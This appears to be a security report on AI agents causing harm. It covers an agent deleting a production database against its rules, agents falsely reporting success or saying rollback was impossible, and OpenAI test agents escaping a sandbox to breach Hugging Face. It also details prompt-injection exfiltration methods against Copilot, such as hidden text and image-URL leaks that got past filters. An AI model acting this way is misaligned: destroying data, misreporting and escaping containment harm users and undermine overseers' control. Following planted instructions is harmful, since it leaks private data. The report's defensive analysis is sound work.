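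Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of Cooper and Crane making contact on the Sunday, according to Leib (2026) in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Neither company has said which copy it came from. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* notes that PocketOS had to work from the three-month-old backup until then. Crane could not see or use the surviving copies, and more than 30 hours after the deletion Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible. An extortionist would have been in a strong position during those two days, even though the data still existed.

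Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token, as well as an old part of the API that lacked the delay. Crane blamed Cursor and, more strongly, Railway. Many X users blamed PocketOS. These explanations can all be true, since a token with fewer permissions or a delay on the API would have prevented most of the damage however badly the agent behaved.

### The agent's "confession"

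After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it. The agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. Crane presented this reply as "the agent on the record", and much of the news coverage quoted it.

The agent's explanation is weak evidence of why it acted. A language model answers a question about its motives like any other, by generating text that fits what came before, which here included the deletion, the rules and a demand for an explanation. The guess about staging may well be what went wrong, but the model could have written the same sentence even if the cause was different. The request to Railway is much better evidence, and Crane and Abdelwahab both reproduce it in the same form.

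In its answer, the agent quoted a rule against destructive commands in git, the program that tracks changes to source code, unless the user asks for them. The quotation can be checked against Cursor's documented instructions and PocketOS's own, which Crane says it matches. The rule did not mention cloud storage, but its purpose was clear enough, and it did not stop the agent. Crane concludes that the token system and the API have to enforce such limits, and this conclusion does not depend on the confession.

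### What Railway changed

Railway's product update *Undoable volume deletes* (1 May 2026) announced that deletions through the API now also take effect only after 48 hours. Railway delayed the deletion of backups as well, and Abdelwahab promised to re-examine how customers choose a token's access. Abdelwahab also recommends connecting agents through Railway's server for AI tools, which issues short-lived tokens for the projects a user selects. Agents can still misuse the tools they are given, so the claim that the server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue" is overstated.

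The delay would prevent an exact repeat of the PocketOS incident, but not every way of destroying data. In Railway's *Production Data Loss*, a support thread from May 2026, staff told a customer that the 48 hours apply to a deleted volume, and that there is "no path forward" for a wiped one. In documentation from August, Railway still warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. An attacker could also empty the tables inside a database without deleting or wiping the volume. In Railway's *Volume data loss*, staff told another customer whose tables had turned up empty that they could restore them only if the customer had already switched on backups or point-in-time recovery, which restores a database to its state at a chosen time.

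These gaps matter more for attacks than for accidents, because an attacker can read the documentation and choose a deletion method that can't be undone, while an agent that makes a mistake uses whichever method it happens to find.

### Replit and Amazon Q in 2025

In July 2025, before the PocketOS incident, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from Replit, whose platform lets people build software by describing it, when the agent deleted a live database (Fortune, 2025). The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. As with PocketOS, no attacker was involved. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the live system, but the freeze was only an instruction, and the agent still had permission to change the database.

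The agent then told Lemkin that Replit's rollback function would not work in this case. Lemkin tried it anyway and recovered the data. He later said he should have challenged the agent. Had he believed it, he might have given up on data that still existed. This risk is a more practical reason than the PocketOS confession not to rely on an agent's account of its own mistakes.

Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from production databases. However, according to Replit's 2026 documentation, a rollback leaves the database unchanged by default, and restoring production data requires a separate procedure.

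In the other case from that month, an attacker targeted Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant that programmers install as an extension to their code editor. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that the extension's build system held a GitHub token with too broad a scope. The attacker used the token to add code to the extension's public repository, and Amazon's release process automatically included that code in the next version. According to mbgsec's *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands* (2025), Amazon published this version on 17 July and began investigating only on 23 July, after reports from security researchers.

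404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* quotes the prompt in the added code, which told the agent to return the computer "to a near-factory state" and delete files and cloud resources. A syntax error kept the code from running, and AWS found no changes to customers' systems. According to SC Media, the attacker told reporters that the wiper was defective on purpose, as a warning about Amazon's security. Either way, Amazon had already shipped the code, and a fault in it protected customers.

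If the prompt had worked for a programmer with rights over the company's cloud account, the agent could also have deleted the backups. A filter on emails and web pages would not have caught the instruction, because the instruction was inside the product.

### How common such deletions are

The largest count comes from the security company Cyera. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) collected 7,246 public records of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026 and classified 344 as verified cases relevant to companies. In 188 of those, an AI system did harm without an outside attacker. The category for deleted data and code has 65 incidents, mostly caused by coding agents.

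Cyera has a commercial interest in the subject. Two months later it published *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026), part of a series promoting the launch of its product Agent Guardian. The selection also has weaknesses. Halamish and Tokarev used Claude Opus 4.7 to filter and group the records, then reviewed the results by hand. Their three main categories add up to 218 incidents, not 188, and they don't explain the difference, so it is unclear how many of the 65 deletions belong to the 188 cases. They say PocketOS permanently lost some recent data, although Railway had said a month earlier that it had restored everything. They also count robotaxis that stopped in traffic, which are weak evidence about agents with company credentials.

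Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a steep rise from December, which they link to the spread of coding agents. More use would produce more accidents even if agents had become more careful, and publicity would lead people to report more of them. But companies that manage to restore their data may never report the loss. The catalogue is reasonable evidence that agents have deleted valuable data dozens of times without an attacker's help, but it can't show how often this happens per agent or per task.

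### Delayed deletion

A deletion delay, or soft delete, hides the data immediately but keeps it recoverable for a fixed period. It costs little and works well for accidental deletions. Against an attacker who controls the agent's account, it works only if the account cannot shorten the delay and somebody notices the deletion before the period ends.

A 48-hour window for restoring deleted data may close before a company notices the deletion. PocketOS lost its database on a Friday afternoon, so the window would have closed on Sunday afternoon. Crane noticed within minutes because the live system had failed. An attacker who deletes only the backups causes no outage, so the company may not notice until it needs them. Railway emails the customer a restoration link after a deletion, but if the agent can manage that mailbox, an attacker can use it to delete the email. The NCSC recommends combining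 a delay with an alert that will arrive even if an attacker has compromised the company's own systems.

The delay also has to be out of the account's control. Microsoft warns that an attacker using a compromised account with sufficient rights can disable soft delete before deleting the backups. Storm-0501 encrypted some of the victim's storage with a new key, then deleted the key to make the data unreadable. But Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, keeps deleted keys for 90 days by default, and this delay held, so the victim could retrieve the key.

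Backups can expire before a company notices that its data has been damaged. Railway keeps daily backups for six days, weekly ones for a month and monthly ones for three months. If an attacker quietly alters records and the company notices after 20 days, every remaining daily backup contains the false records, but there is still a clean weekly backup made at most a week before the first change. After 40 days, only a monthly backup is clean, and it may be a month older than the first change. After three months, no clean copy is left. The NCSC also advises keeping backups for a fixed time rather than keeping a fixed number, because an attacker could otherwise push out the good copies by quickly making many bad ones.

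### Write-once storage

Write-once, or immutable, storage prevents anyone from changing or deleting a copy before a date set in advance. The Storm-0501 attack is the best test of it among the cases here, because the attackers had full administrative rights. Some of their deletions failed at first because of resource locks, which prevent the deletion of whatever they are attached to, or immutability policies on the stored data. The attackers then deleted many of the locks and policies and continued deleting data. Where an immutability policy remained, they could not delete the data, so they turned to encryption.

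The immutability policies that the attackers deleted were probably unlocked, though Microsoft does not say which of the victim's policies were locked. Panther's *Detecting and Hunting for Cloud Ransomware Part 3* explains that once a customer locks a time-based immutability policy in Azure, nobody can remove or shorten it. An unlocked policy stops an agent from deleting data by mistake, but an attacker with the right permission can remove the policy first.

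The drawback of a locked policy is that even the company cannot undo it. The company must pay for the storage until the period ends, and wait until then to delete any backed-up data it should not have kept.

### Separate credentials and a second person

A company can also keep its backups under a credential that the agent does not have, but this fails if the agent can find that credential. The token at PocketOS was unrelated to the agent's task, but it was in a file the agent could read. A separate credential is also of little use if one administrator controls both accounts, because an attacker who becomes that administrator can grant themselves access, as Storm-0501 did.

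Disconnecting a backup is a stronger form of separation. The NCSC's *Offline backups in an online world* recommends keeping at least one backup offline at any time, so that a single incident cannot affect them all. The offline copy is only as recent as its last connection, so the company may lose a few days of data, but no credential gives an agent access to the copy while it is offline.

Approval by a second person protects backups when the request goes through a channel that the agent doesn't control. The strictest version in the NCSC's principles forbids all destructive requests from the customer's accounts, including accounts used by administrators and software. The customer and the backup provider agree in advance on another way to authorise an exceptional deletion. Crane similarly asks for a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, but his first example is typing the volume's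 name, which an agent can easily do. His other examples, a text message or an email, work only if the agent cannot read them.

The table summarises how well these measures work against an attacker who can do everything the agent's account allows, and against one who also has administrative rights over the company's cloud account.

| Protection | Attacker controls the agent's account | Attacker also has administrative rights |
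|---|---|---|
| Delayed deletion | Holds if someone notices in time and the account cannot change the delay | Often fails, unless the provider fixes the delay |
| Write-once storage, locked | Holds until the period ends | Holds until the period ends |
| Backups under separate credentials | Holds if the agent cannot find or obtain them | Fails if the same administrator controls both |
| Offline copy | Holds while disconnected | Holds while disconnected |
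| Approval by a second person through another channel | Holds if that person refuses | Holds only if the provider enforces it |

An agent with administrative rights belongs in the last column from the start, which is a good reason not to give it any.

### Testing whether a backup can be restored

None of these measures helps if the backup does not work. Compare the Cloud (2026) reports on a survey of more than 900 senior IT, security and risk leaders by Veeam, which sells backup software. In the survey, 90% of organisations were confident that they could recover from a cyber incident, but only 28% of ransomware victims had fully restored their data. The gap is wide, although the two percentages describe different groups and Veeam benefits from the alarming figure.

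Two accidents from late 2026 ended differently because only one left a usable backup. In October, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* described how an agent had reportedly erased the finished season of a Swedish television show from a production server. The backup system had failed, so the makers had to edit the season again from the raw footage. The broadcaster, TV4, blamed "the human factor" and not AI. In November, Claude deleted a syllabus and a year of lecture notes belonging to the law professor William Baude, who had asked it only to renumber pages. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that Baude recovered the files because Dropbox had kept earlier versions outside Claude's reach.

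The NCSC recommends testing restoration regularly. For a company that uses agents, the most informative test is to restore the data without any account or credential the agent could have reached. PocketOS would have failed this test on 24 April, because Railway's staff had to recover its only recent copies.

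## Copying confidential data out of an organisation

A company can restore deleted data from a backup, but it cannot take back a copy that a thief holds. Copying also leaves the original in place, so it does not cause an outage like the one at PocketOS that would alert staff.

### The three conditions for theft through an agent

An attacker can trick an agent into leaking data if the agent has access to private data, is exposed to untrusted content, and can communicate externally (Willison, 2025, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*).

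The last of these is easy to overlook, because an agent that cannot send email may still be able to request a web page, load an image or show its user a link. Each of these involves a web address, and an attacker can tell the agent to include the data in it. Whoever runs the website then finds the data in its log of visits. One tool can supply all three conditions. Willison's example is GitHub's official server for connecting agents. It let them read public issues, which anyone can file, read private repositories, and create pull requests (proposed changes to code) that could expose what they had read.

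Suppose a company's support agent reads incoming tickets, looks up customer records and emails its replies. An attacker opens a ticket about a late parcel and includes an instruction, in white text on a white background, to look up the 50 newest customers and put their addresses in the reply. If the agent follows the instruction, it emails the addresses to the attacker. The attack depends on all three of the agent's abilities, so removing any one of them stops it.

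| Condition removed | Change to the support desk | Effect on the attack | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to private data | The agent can read help articles but no customer records | The reply contains no addresses | The agent can't tell anyone where a parcel is |
| Exposure to untrusted content | Staff read each ticket and type a request to the agent | The hidden instruction never reaches the agent | Staff read every ticket |
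| A way to send data out | The agent writes a draft that only staff can send | The addresses get no further than the draft, if staff notice them | Staff check every reply |

A less drastic option is to narrow the first condition instead of removing it. If the agent can open only the record of the customer who wrote the ticket, an attacker who writes one can get only their own record, and the agent can still answer questions about parcels. Limiting replies to the address on the ticket would not help, because that address belongs to the attacker.

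### EchoLeak and ReLeak

In early 2025, Microsoft 365 Copilot met all three conditions, although Microsoft had tried to block the ways data could leave. Copilot answers an employee's questions using the emails and files that the employee can open. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs an attack on Copilot that researchers at Aim Security developed that January. The attacker sends the employee an email. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, for example about a project, Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents. Instructions in the email tell Copilot to write the most sensitive details it found into a web address and include that address in its answer.

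Aim's researchers had to get past three safeguards. A classifier meant to catch prompt injection missed these instructions because they read like a request to the human recipient. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it didn't recognise links written with the address on a separate line. The third safeguard allowed the chat window to load images only from approved domains. The researchers made Copilot present the address as an image, which the window loads without a click, and routed the request through an approved Microsoft Teams service, which then contacted the attacker's server. The email also told Copilot not to mention it, and the employee would have seen at most a broken image.

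Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025, a month before Aim published it, and found no evidence that anyone had exploited it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5.

Only researchers are known to have used EchoLeak, so Reddy and Gujral go too far in calling it the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized" to take data from a production system. The technique was not entirely new either. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a Copilot flaw from February 2024 in which a phishing email made the assistant hide inbox data in a link, and Willison, in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (2025), called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Unlike the earlier Copilot attack,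 EchoLeak did not need the user to click a link; the user only had to ask Copilot an ordinary question.

On 3 December 2026, the same research team, now at Cato Networks, published three more attacks of this kind on Copilot. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents them as successors to EchoLeak. Each begins with an email that the employee doesn't have to open, but the data leaves by a different route. The details in the table come from *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026).

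| What the email made Copilot do | How the data left | Microsoft's fix |
|---|---|---|
| Put data into the address of an image | Microsoft's Bing service fetched the image | 15 November |
| Save an Office or PDF file containing a link with data in it | Microsoft's background processing accessed the file | 11 November |
| Run Python code | The code got around a block on network access and contacted an outside server | 17 September |

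Cato reported all three flaws by 20 August, so the image attack remained possible for at least twelve weeks after Microsoft learned of it. Two of the three routes again ran through Microsoft's own services. Copilot had gained new abilities since EchoLeak, such as writing files and running code, and each one gave the researchers another way to get data out.

Cato, which sells AI security products, knows of no real victims, but Microsoft's patches confirm that the flaws existed. Another security company, Varonis, found a related flaw in June. *SearchLeak* (Varonis, 2026) describes an attack on Copilot's enterprise search that could take emails, files and login codes after a single click on a link. The link used a genuine microsoft.com address, so filters for suspicious links were unlikely to flag it, as The Next Web points out. These cases are good evidence that a well-funded vendor can repeatedly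 miss ways for data to leak from its own product, but they don't show how often criminals find such flaws first.

### Vertex AI and the agent's own cloud identity

An attacker can copy a database without passing the data through an agent if the agent leaks a credential that opens the database. In March 2026, Unit 42's *Double Agents* demonstrated this on Vertex AI, Google Cloud's platform for building and running agents. Unit 42 is the research team of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks.

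The researchers deployed their own agent in a controlled environment and gave it a malicious tool. Google automatically gave the agent the identity of a "service agent", a service account that Google creates and manages. Whenever anyone called the agent, the tool queried Google's metadata service, an internal address where programs running on Google's cloud can get details about their machine, including credentials. The metadata service returned the service agent's token, and the tool included it in the agent's response.

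With that token, the researchers could list and read every storage bucket (a container for files) in the customer's project, including any unrelated to the agent. These permissions came with the default identity. The token also let them download private software images belonging to Google, but it didn't give them access to a restricted Google bucket whose name they had found.

The token's scopes also covered Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive, and customers could not edit those scopes. To read someone's mail, though, the identity would also have needed a separate permission, which Google doesn't grant by default. Unit 42 acknowledges that this was an effective barrier, but objects that it was the only layer of protection when there should have been two.

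Google responded by revising its documentation to explain which accounts and resources Vertex AI uses. It recommended that customers replace the default identity with their own service account, with only the permissions the agent needs. It also changed the deployment process, so Unit 42's original code may no longer work. Google confirmed that the service agent could not have altered the software images that other customers run. Unit 42 does not report that Google narrowed the default permissions, so customers should check them.

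The demonstration is strong evidence of what the default token allowed, but weaker evidence that an outsider could have obtained one, because the researchers owned the project and installed the malicious tool themselves. Unit 42 suggests that an attacker could disguise such a tool as a useful ready-made agent and share it online. Unit 42 did not test this, but it is plausible because attackers already publish malicious software packages this way. The attack did not use prompt injection, so a model that resisted every planted instruction would not have prevented it.

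### Salesloft Drift and stolen tokens

In August 2025, thieves stole data from many companies using credentials that belonged to Drift, an AI chat agent from the sales software company Salesloft. They are not known to have used the agent's model. Customers had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept records of their own clients. The connection relied on OAuth tokens, which let one service act inside another without a password, and on refresh tokens, which obtain new tokens when the old ones expire.

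Google Threat Intelligence Group found that the thieves used stolen Drift tokens to export large volumes of Salesforce data from at least 8 to 18 August. It told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. According to ThaiCERT's *UNC6395 Targets Salesloft in Drift OAuth Token Theft Campaign* (2025), the stolen records included support cases, accounts, users and sales opportunities, and the thieves wanted keys to other services, such as Amazon's cloud and the data platform Snowflake. Support cases can contain these keys because people paste them in when asking for help. Google's researchers judged that the thieves mainly wanted credentials.

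Salesloft revoked the connections between Drift and Salesforce on 20 August, according to the security company Field Effect. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the thieves had also compromised tokens for Drift's email integration, which gave them limited access to some Google Workspace accounts. Decipher's *UNC6395 Expands Data Theft Campaign to Email OAuth Tokens* (2025) reports that Google then advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised. A company that had replaced only its Salesforce token would still have needed to replace any others connected to Drift.

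CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* linked the thefts to a "third-party AI agent" in its headline. The tokens were the agent's, but the thieves could have done the same with tokens from any other program that had this access, so the case is not evidence about prompt injection. It is still the best evidence here of what thieves can do with an agent's credentials, because the victims were real companies rather than researchers' test accounts.

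### Restricting where data can go

The most direct control on data theft through an agent is a list of the destinations it may send data to. In Willison's experience, vendors that learn of such a leak usually fix it promptly by blocking the route by which data gets out. Amazon, for example, stopped its assistant Amazon Q for Business from displaying clickable links at all, according to *Trust No AI*. Users of such an assistant can no longer click through from an answer to its source. A list of permitted sites reduces a research agent's usefulness much more, since the agent can't know in advance which sites it will need.

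A permitted destination can also pass data on. This was the flaw in EchoLeak, where the Teams service was on the approved list and would fetch any address it was given. A company should check what each permitted service can be made to contact, and whether outsiders can read anything the agent writes there. A code-hosting site is a poor choice for the list if the agent can post to public pages.

The restriction must also cover every route by which data can leave. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes an attack on Rovo, an agent from the software company Atlassian, that leaked support tickets and internal documents despite settings that let an organisation control web search. A firewall in the customer's office may not help, because many agents run on the vendor's servers, where only the vendor can enforce the restriction. In ShadowLeak, a 2025 attack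 on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, the request containing data from a Gmail inbox came from the vendor's servers and might not appear in the customer's own monitoring.

An agent can leak some data even when it cannot write its own web addresses. Suppose it may open any of 64 fixed pages on a permitted site, and the attacker can see which pages it opens. Each choice among *n* pages conveys log₂ *n* bits of information, so each visit here conveys 6 bits. A six-digit login code contains about 20 bits, so four visits would reveal it. A 40-character key drawn from 64 symbols would take 40 visits. Copying a customer database this way would be far too slow, but the Drift thieves mainly wanted keys. Making the agent open pages in a fixed order would stop this leak, but the agent would be of little use for research if it couldn't choose what to read.

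### Limiting how much an agent can read

A limit on query volume accepts that some data may get out and caps the amount. A support agent that needs one customer record per ticket has no reason to read 100,000 in an hour. Suppose, for illustration, that a company has 500,000 customer records and its agent handles at most 300 tickets a day. With a limit of 300 records a day, a thief who held the agent's token for the 11 days of the Drift campaign could copy at most

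300 × 11 = 3,300 records,

or 0.66% of the total. As with limits on trades, the service itself, here the database, has to enforce the cap, because a thief with the token can bypass the agent's software.

This restriction hinders tasks that legitimately need many records, such as a monthly report on all complaints. The company can run these tasks under a separate credential, or have the database calculate totals and give the agent only the results.

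A limit on volume protects a large collection better than it protects a single valuable record. The Drift thieves exported data in bulk and searched it for keys afterwards. With a limit, they could have searched inside Salesforce first and exported only the matches. Amazon's long-term access keys begin with AKIA, so one search might find every support case that contains such a key. The organisation could instead let the support agent look up records by order number but not search their text. The agent could not then find earlier cases like the one it is working on, which is among the more useful things such an agent can do.

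### Separating untrusted text from private data

A company can also divide the work between two agents so that neither reads both text from strangers and private data. At the support desk, the first agent would read the ticket and fill in a form with an order number and one of ten types of problem. The second would read the form and the customer's record, then write the reply. Only the first agent would read the hidden instruction about the 50 addresses, and it would have no access to customer records.

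This works only if the form is strict. If the first agent can add a summary in its own words, an attacker can try to get the instruction into the summary. But a strict form leaves out details, such as the parcel arriving wet and a neighbour signing for it. An attacker can also make the first agent enter another customer's order number, and the reply may then reveal that customer's address. Ordinary software can prevent this by checking that the order belongs to the person who wrote the ticket. Research systems such as CaMeL and FIDES handle this more flexibly by tracking where each piece of data may flow.

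Reddy and Gujral suggest a weaker kind of separation, in which the software puts tags around text from outside and tells the model not to follow any instructions inside them. They think strict partitioning could have blocked EchoLeak. Tags may help, but the model can still follow those instructions. They also mention a stronger measure in Microsoft's patches, which reportedly let customers keep outside communications away from Copilot in some contexts. An employee who asks what a supplier has promised may then get an incomplete answer, because the supplier's emails would be excluded.

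### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the three conditions into a rule for designers. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties should not work autonomously. A person must approve its actions, or the company must have another reliable way to validate them. Property C is broader than Willison's third condition, so the rule also applies to payments and deletions.

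Meta's main example is an email assistant that receives spam telling it to forward the user's inbox to an attacker. Meta gives three ways to prevent this. The assistant can process only emails from trusted senders, which removes its exposure to untrusted input. It can run in a test environment without real emails, which removes its access to private data. It can also be limited to sending messages to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft, which restricts its ability to send data out.

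These options reduce an agent's usefulness by very different amounts. An email assistant without access to private data (B) has no inbox to manage. Without untrusted input (A), it ignores every new customer, and an attacker who takes over a trusted sender's account can still reach it. Removing its ability to send email on its own (C) preserves most of its usefulness, but the protection may then depend on a person who reads each draft. Meta warns that users may approve actions without checking them.

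Designers may also misjudge which properties an agent has. In 2025 the Teams service gave Copilot property C, but a designer might reasonably have concluded that it had only A and B, because it could not send emails and Microsoft filtered its links and images. Applying the rule therefore requires knowing every route by which an agent can send data out, and Microsoft did not know them all in 2025 or 2026.

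Meta allows an agent to change its properties during a session, so it could research a question on the web and then lose all outside communication before it opens internal files. The agent must not regain outside communication later in the session, because any planted text is still in its context when it reads the files. Starting a new session clears the context but not the agent's saved notes, so a company that relies on new sessions must treat those notes as untrusted input too.

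Meta concedes that some sought-after uses don't fit the rule, such as background processes where asking a person for approval is disruptive or ineffective. It also says the rule supplements least privilege, which matters most when a thief has the credential. Even if a Drift customer had required approval for every message the agent sent, the thieves would still have exported its Salesforce records, because their requests went straight to Salesforce.

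## Why harmful actions go unnoticed, and how they are detected

The attackers who stole Drift's tokens began exporting customer records at least 12 days before Salesloft revoked the connections. Many security tools scan for signs of a break-in, such as repeated failed logins or known malicious software. An attacker who has a working token, or who controls the agent itself, need not produce either.

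### The parts of silent execution

Five conditions allow a harmful action to pass as normal activity:

1. The credential is valid, so the service accepts the request and records no failed login.
2. The agent's standing permissions cover the action, so nobody has to approve it.
3. The log entry contains a trusted identity, which delays detection in the six agencies' procurement scenario.
4. The action resembles routine work. A payment agent makes payments all day, and one more doesn't stand out.
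5. The action may finish before anyone can respond, as the nine-second deletion at PocketOS did.

How long a harmful action stays hidden depends on the type of harm. Deleting backups or copying data causes no outage, unlike the loss of PocketOS's live database. A fraudulent payment may be discovered when the real supplier asks for its money.

### What a log entry leaves out

Suppose the invoice agent obeys an instruction hidden in an invoice and pays $4,850 into an attacker's account. The finance system might record the payment like this:

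| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Time | 12 November 2026, 09:41:07 UTC |
| Identity | svc-invoice-agent |
| Action | Create payment |
| Recipient | Account ending 4471 |
| Amount | $4,850.00 |
| Authorisation | Valid token |
| Result | Success |

Every field is accurate, and an honest payment would produce the same kind of entry. An investigator would also need to know:

- whose request led to the payment (the clerk's);
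- which input supplied the account number (the invoice with the hidden text);
- which task the payment belonged to (paying this week's matching invoices), because otherwise nobody can tell whether it was part of the agent's assignment.

If several agents share the service account, the entry doesn't even show which agent acted. The finance system does not have these facts because it received only the token and the payment details. If they were recorded at all, they are in the records of the software that runs the agent.

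Errors are harder to trace when agents divide the work. In another scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, separate agents for planning, retrieval and execution together approve a wrong payment. Each agent has a limited role and the logs are fragmented, so investigators struggle to determine which agent or design choice caused the error.

### Finding a baseline for an agent

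Tools for detecting insider threats often learn each employee's normal behaviour, such as working hours, location and the number of files opened in a day, and raise an alert when behaviour departs from it. An agent may work at 3 a.m., connect from a data centre and open 10,000 files because someone gave it a large task. It may also respond to identical prompts with different actions, as the six agencies point out, so even a repeated task may not produce a stable pattern.

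Tight alert thresholds produce many false alarms, but if security staff loosen them, an attacker can do more without triggering an alert. In a hypothetical company, agents perform 50,000 actions a day, one of them harmful, and a detector wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. The detector would raise about 250 false alarms a day, so even if it caught every harmful action, only about one alarm in 251 would be genuine.

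A more useful baseline is the job the agent is supposed to do. The security company Rapid7 suggests watching for data-processing jobs that unexpectedly read stored secrets or query internal services. For the invoice agent, the baseline could be that every payment follows a clerk's request, matches a purchase order and goes to an account already on file. A payment made because of the hidden instruction would break the last rule, regardless of the time of day or how many payments the agent normally makes.

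Checking an agent's actions against a list of expected ones works best for agents with narrow jobs. A general office assistant has no short list of expected actions, and a coding agent may have good reason to open a file that contains a password. The check would also miss a forged invoice that satisfies every rule.

### Agents that report success when the task has failed

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) gives good reason not to rely on an agent's own account of its work to fill gaps in the log. Over two weeks, 20 AI researchers interacted with six agents and tried to make them fail. The agents ran on OpenClaw in isolated virtual machines. They had email accounts, could use the chat service Discord, kept memory between sessions, and had unrestricted shell access. Four used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6.

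Something went wrong in 11 of the 16 cases the paper describes, and the researchers' attempts failed in the other five. In several cases, an agent reported that it had completed a task when the state of the system showed that it had not.

In the clearest example, a researcher emailed a fictional password to Ash, an agent owned by someone else, and asked it to keep the secret. The researcher then pressed Ash to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so after asking for confirmation it reset the email program on its own machine, which cut off its access to the mailbox but did not delete the email. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but its owner checked the mailbox on the email provider's website and found the message still there.

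In another case, a researcher asked the agent Jarvis to list every email from a 12-hour period, and Jarvis listed six. When the researcher asked it to cross-check, it returned 18. The first answer gave no sign that two-thirds of the emails were missing.

The study shows that such failures happen but doesn't measure how often. Shapira and colleagues chose this approach because one counterexample is enough to establish a vulnerability. Their agents also ran on an early set-up in which scheduled tasks often failed to run, and newer models may report more accurately. Still, a company that accepts "done" as proof of deletion could make the same mistake as Ash's correspondent. An attacker can also instruct an agent to give a misleading report, as in EchoLeak, where the attacker's email told Copilot not to mention the email.

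### What the defenders saw at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability with some safeguards switched off, and no outside attacker directed them. The agents got out of the test environment and reached Hugging Face's production systems, where they gained access to credentials and some internal data. Like insiders, they had started with access that OpenAI granted, but at Hugging Face they were intruders who later held valid credentials.

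Hugging Face's timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, grouped into about 6,280 clusters. Hugging Face reconstructed them partly from the agents' own logs, which it recovered from an outside machine the agents had used. Most victims of an intrusion would not have those logs. Hugging Face's own logs were hard to read because the agents had encoded much of their traffic. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators recovered after decoding the traffic.

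About 44% of the actions took place on Saturday 11 July. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of the 17,600 actions failed. Failed attempts can help defenders by producing errors, but thousands of them can also hide the few that succeed.

Accounts of how well the detection worked differ. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, Hugging Face credited a language model that sorts security alerts and wrote that correlating several signals had revealed the intrusion. noze, summarising the later timeline, reports that several tools produced signals but that nobody connected them during the attack. breached.company interprets the timeline as showing that the system connected the alerts but rated them too low. Both secondary accounts describe the severity rating as the weak point. Hugging Face has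 since changed its alerting so that a severe signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

Hugging Face also used language models to analyse the log, and estimated that this took hours rather than the usual days. It first tried commercial models, but they blocked much of the work because the log was full of real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines. A company that plans to rely on a model for this should test it on attack data beforehand.

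### When OpenAI noticed

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models were responsible and wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". A week later, Forlini cited a Reuters report that OpenAI had realised this only after Hugging Face went public on 16 July. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, supports Reuters on the timing and also lists several earlier warnings.

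| Date | What OpenAI saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team observed an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July incidents did not grasp its significance |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected scanning of the internal network | On-call staff traced it to the test and let the test continue |
| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of an internal service | Staff found that agents had gained administrator access, revoked credentials and resumed testing on 7 July |
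| 11–13 July | OpenAI did not notice the agents compromising Hugging Face | The agents continued until Hugging Face stopped them |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool detected unusual use of identities in OpenAI's own systems | Staff began an investigation and stopped the tests |
| 20 July | Staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face and made the connection |

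OpenAI's first statement is therefore accurate only in a narrow sense. Its own tools raised the alert of 19 July, but that alert concerned later activity inside OpenAI, and the company saw no link to Hugging Face at the time. It made the link when it reported the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates the companies' first contact to 16 July, based on a conference talk by OpenAI, while the technical report gives 17 July. OpenAI made that contact as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected.

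Other companies can learn the most from the alert of 27 June. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), responders traced the activity to agents but decided that the test did not need to stop. The agents were taking a hacking test, so signs of hacking were easy to explain as part of it. A baseline of expected behaviour for the test would have helped only if it specified which systems the agents were supposed to attack.

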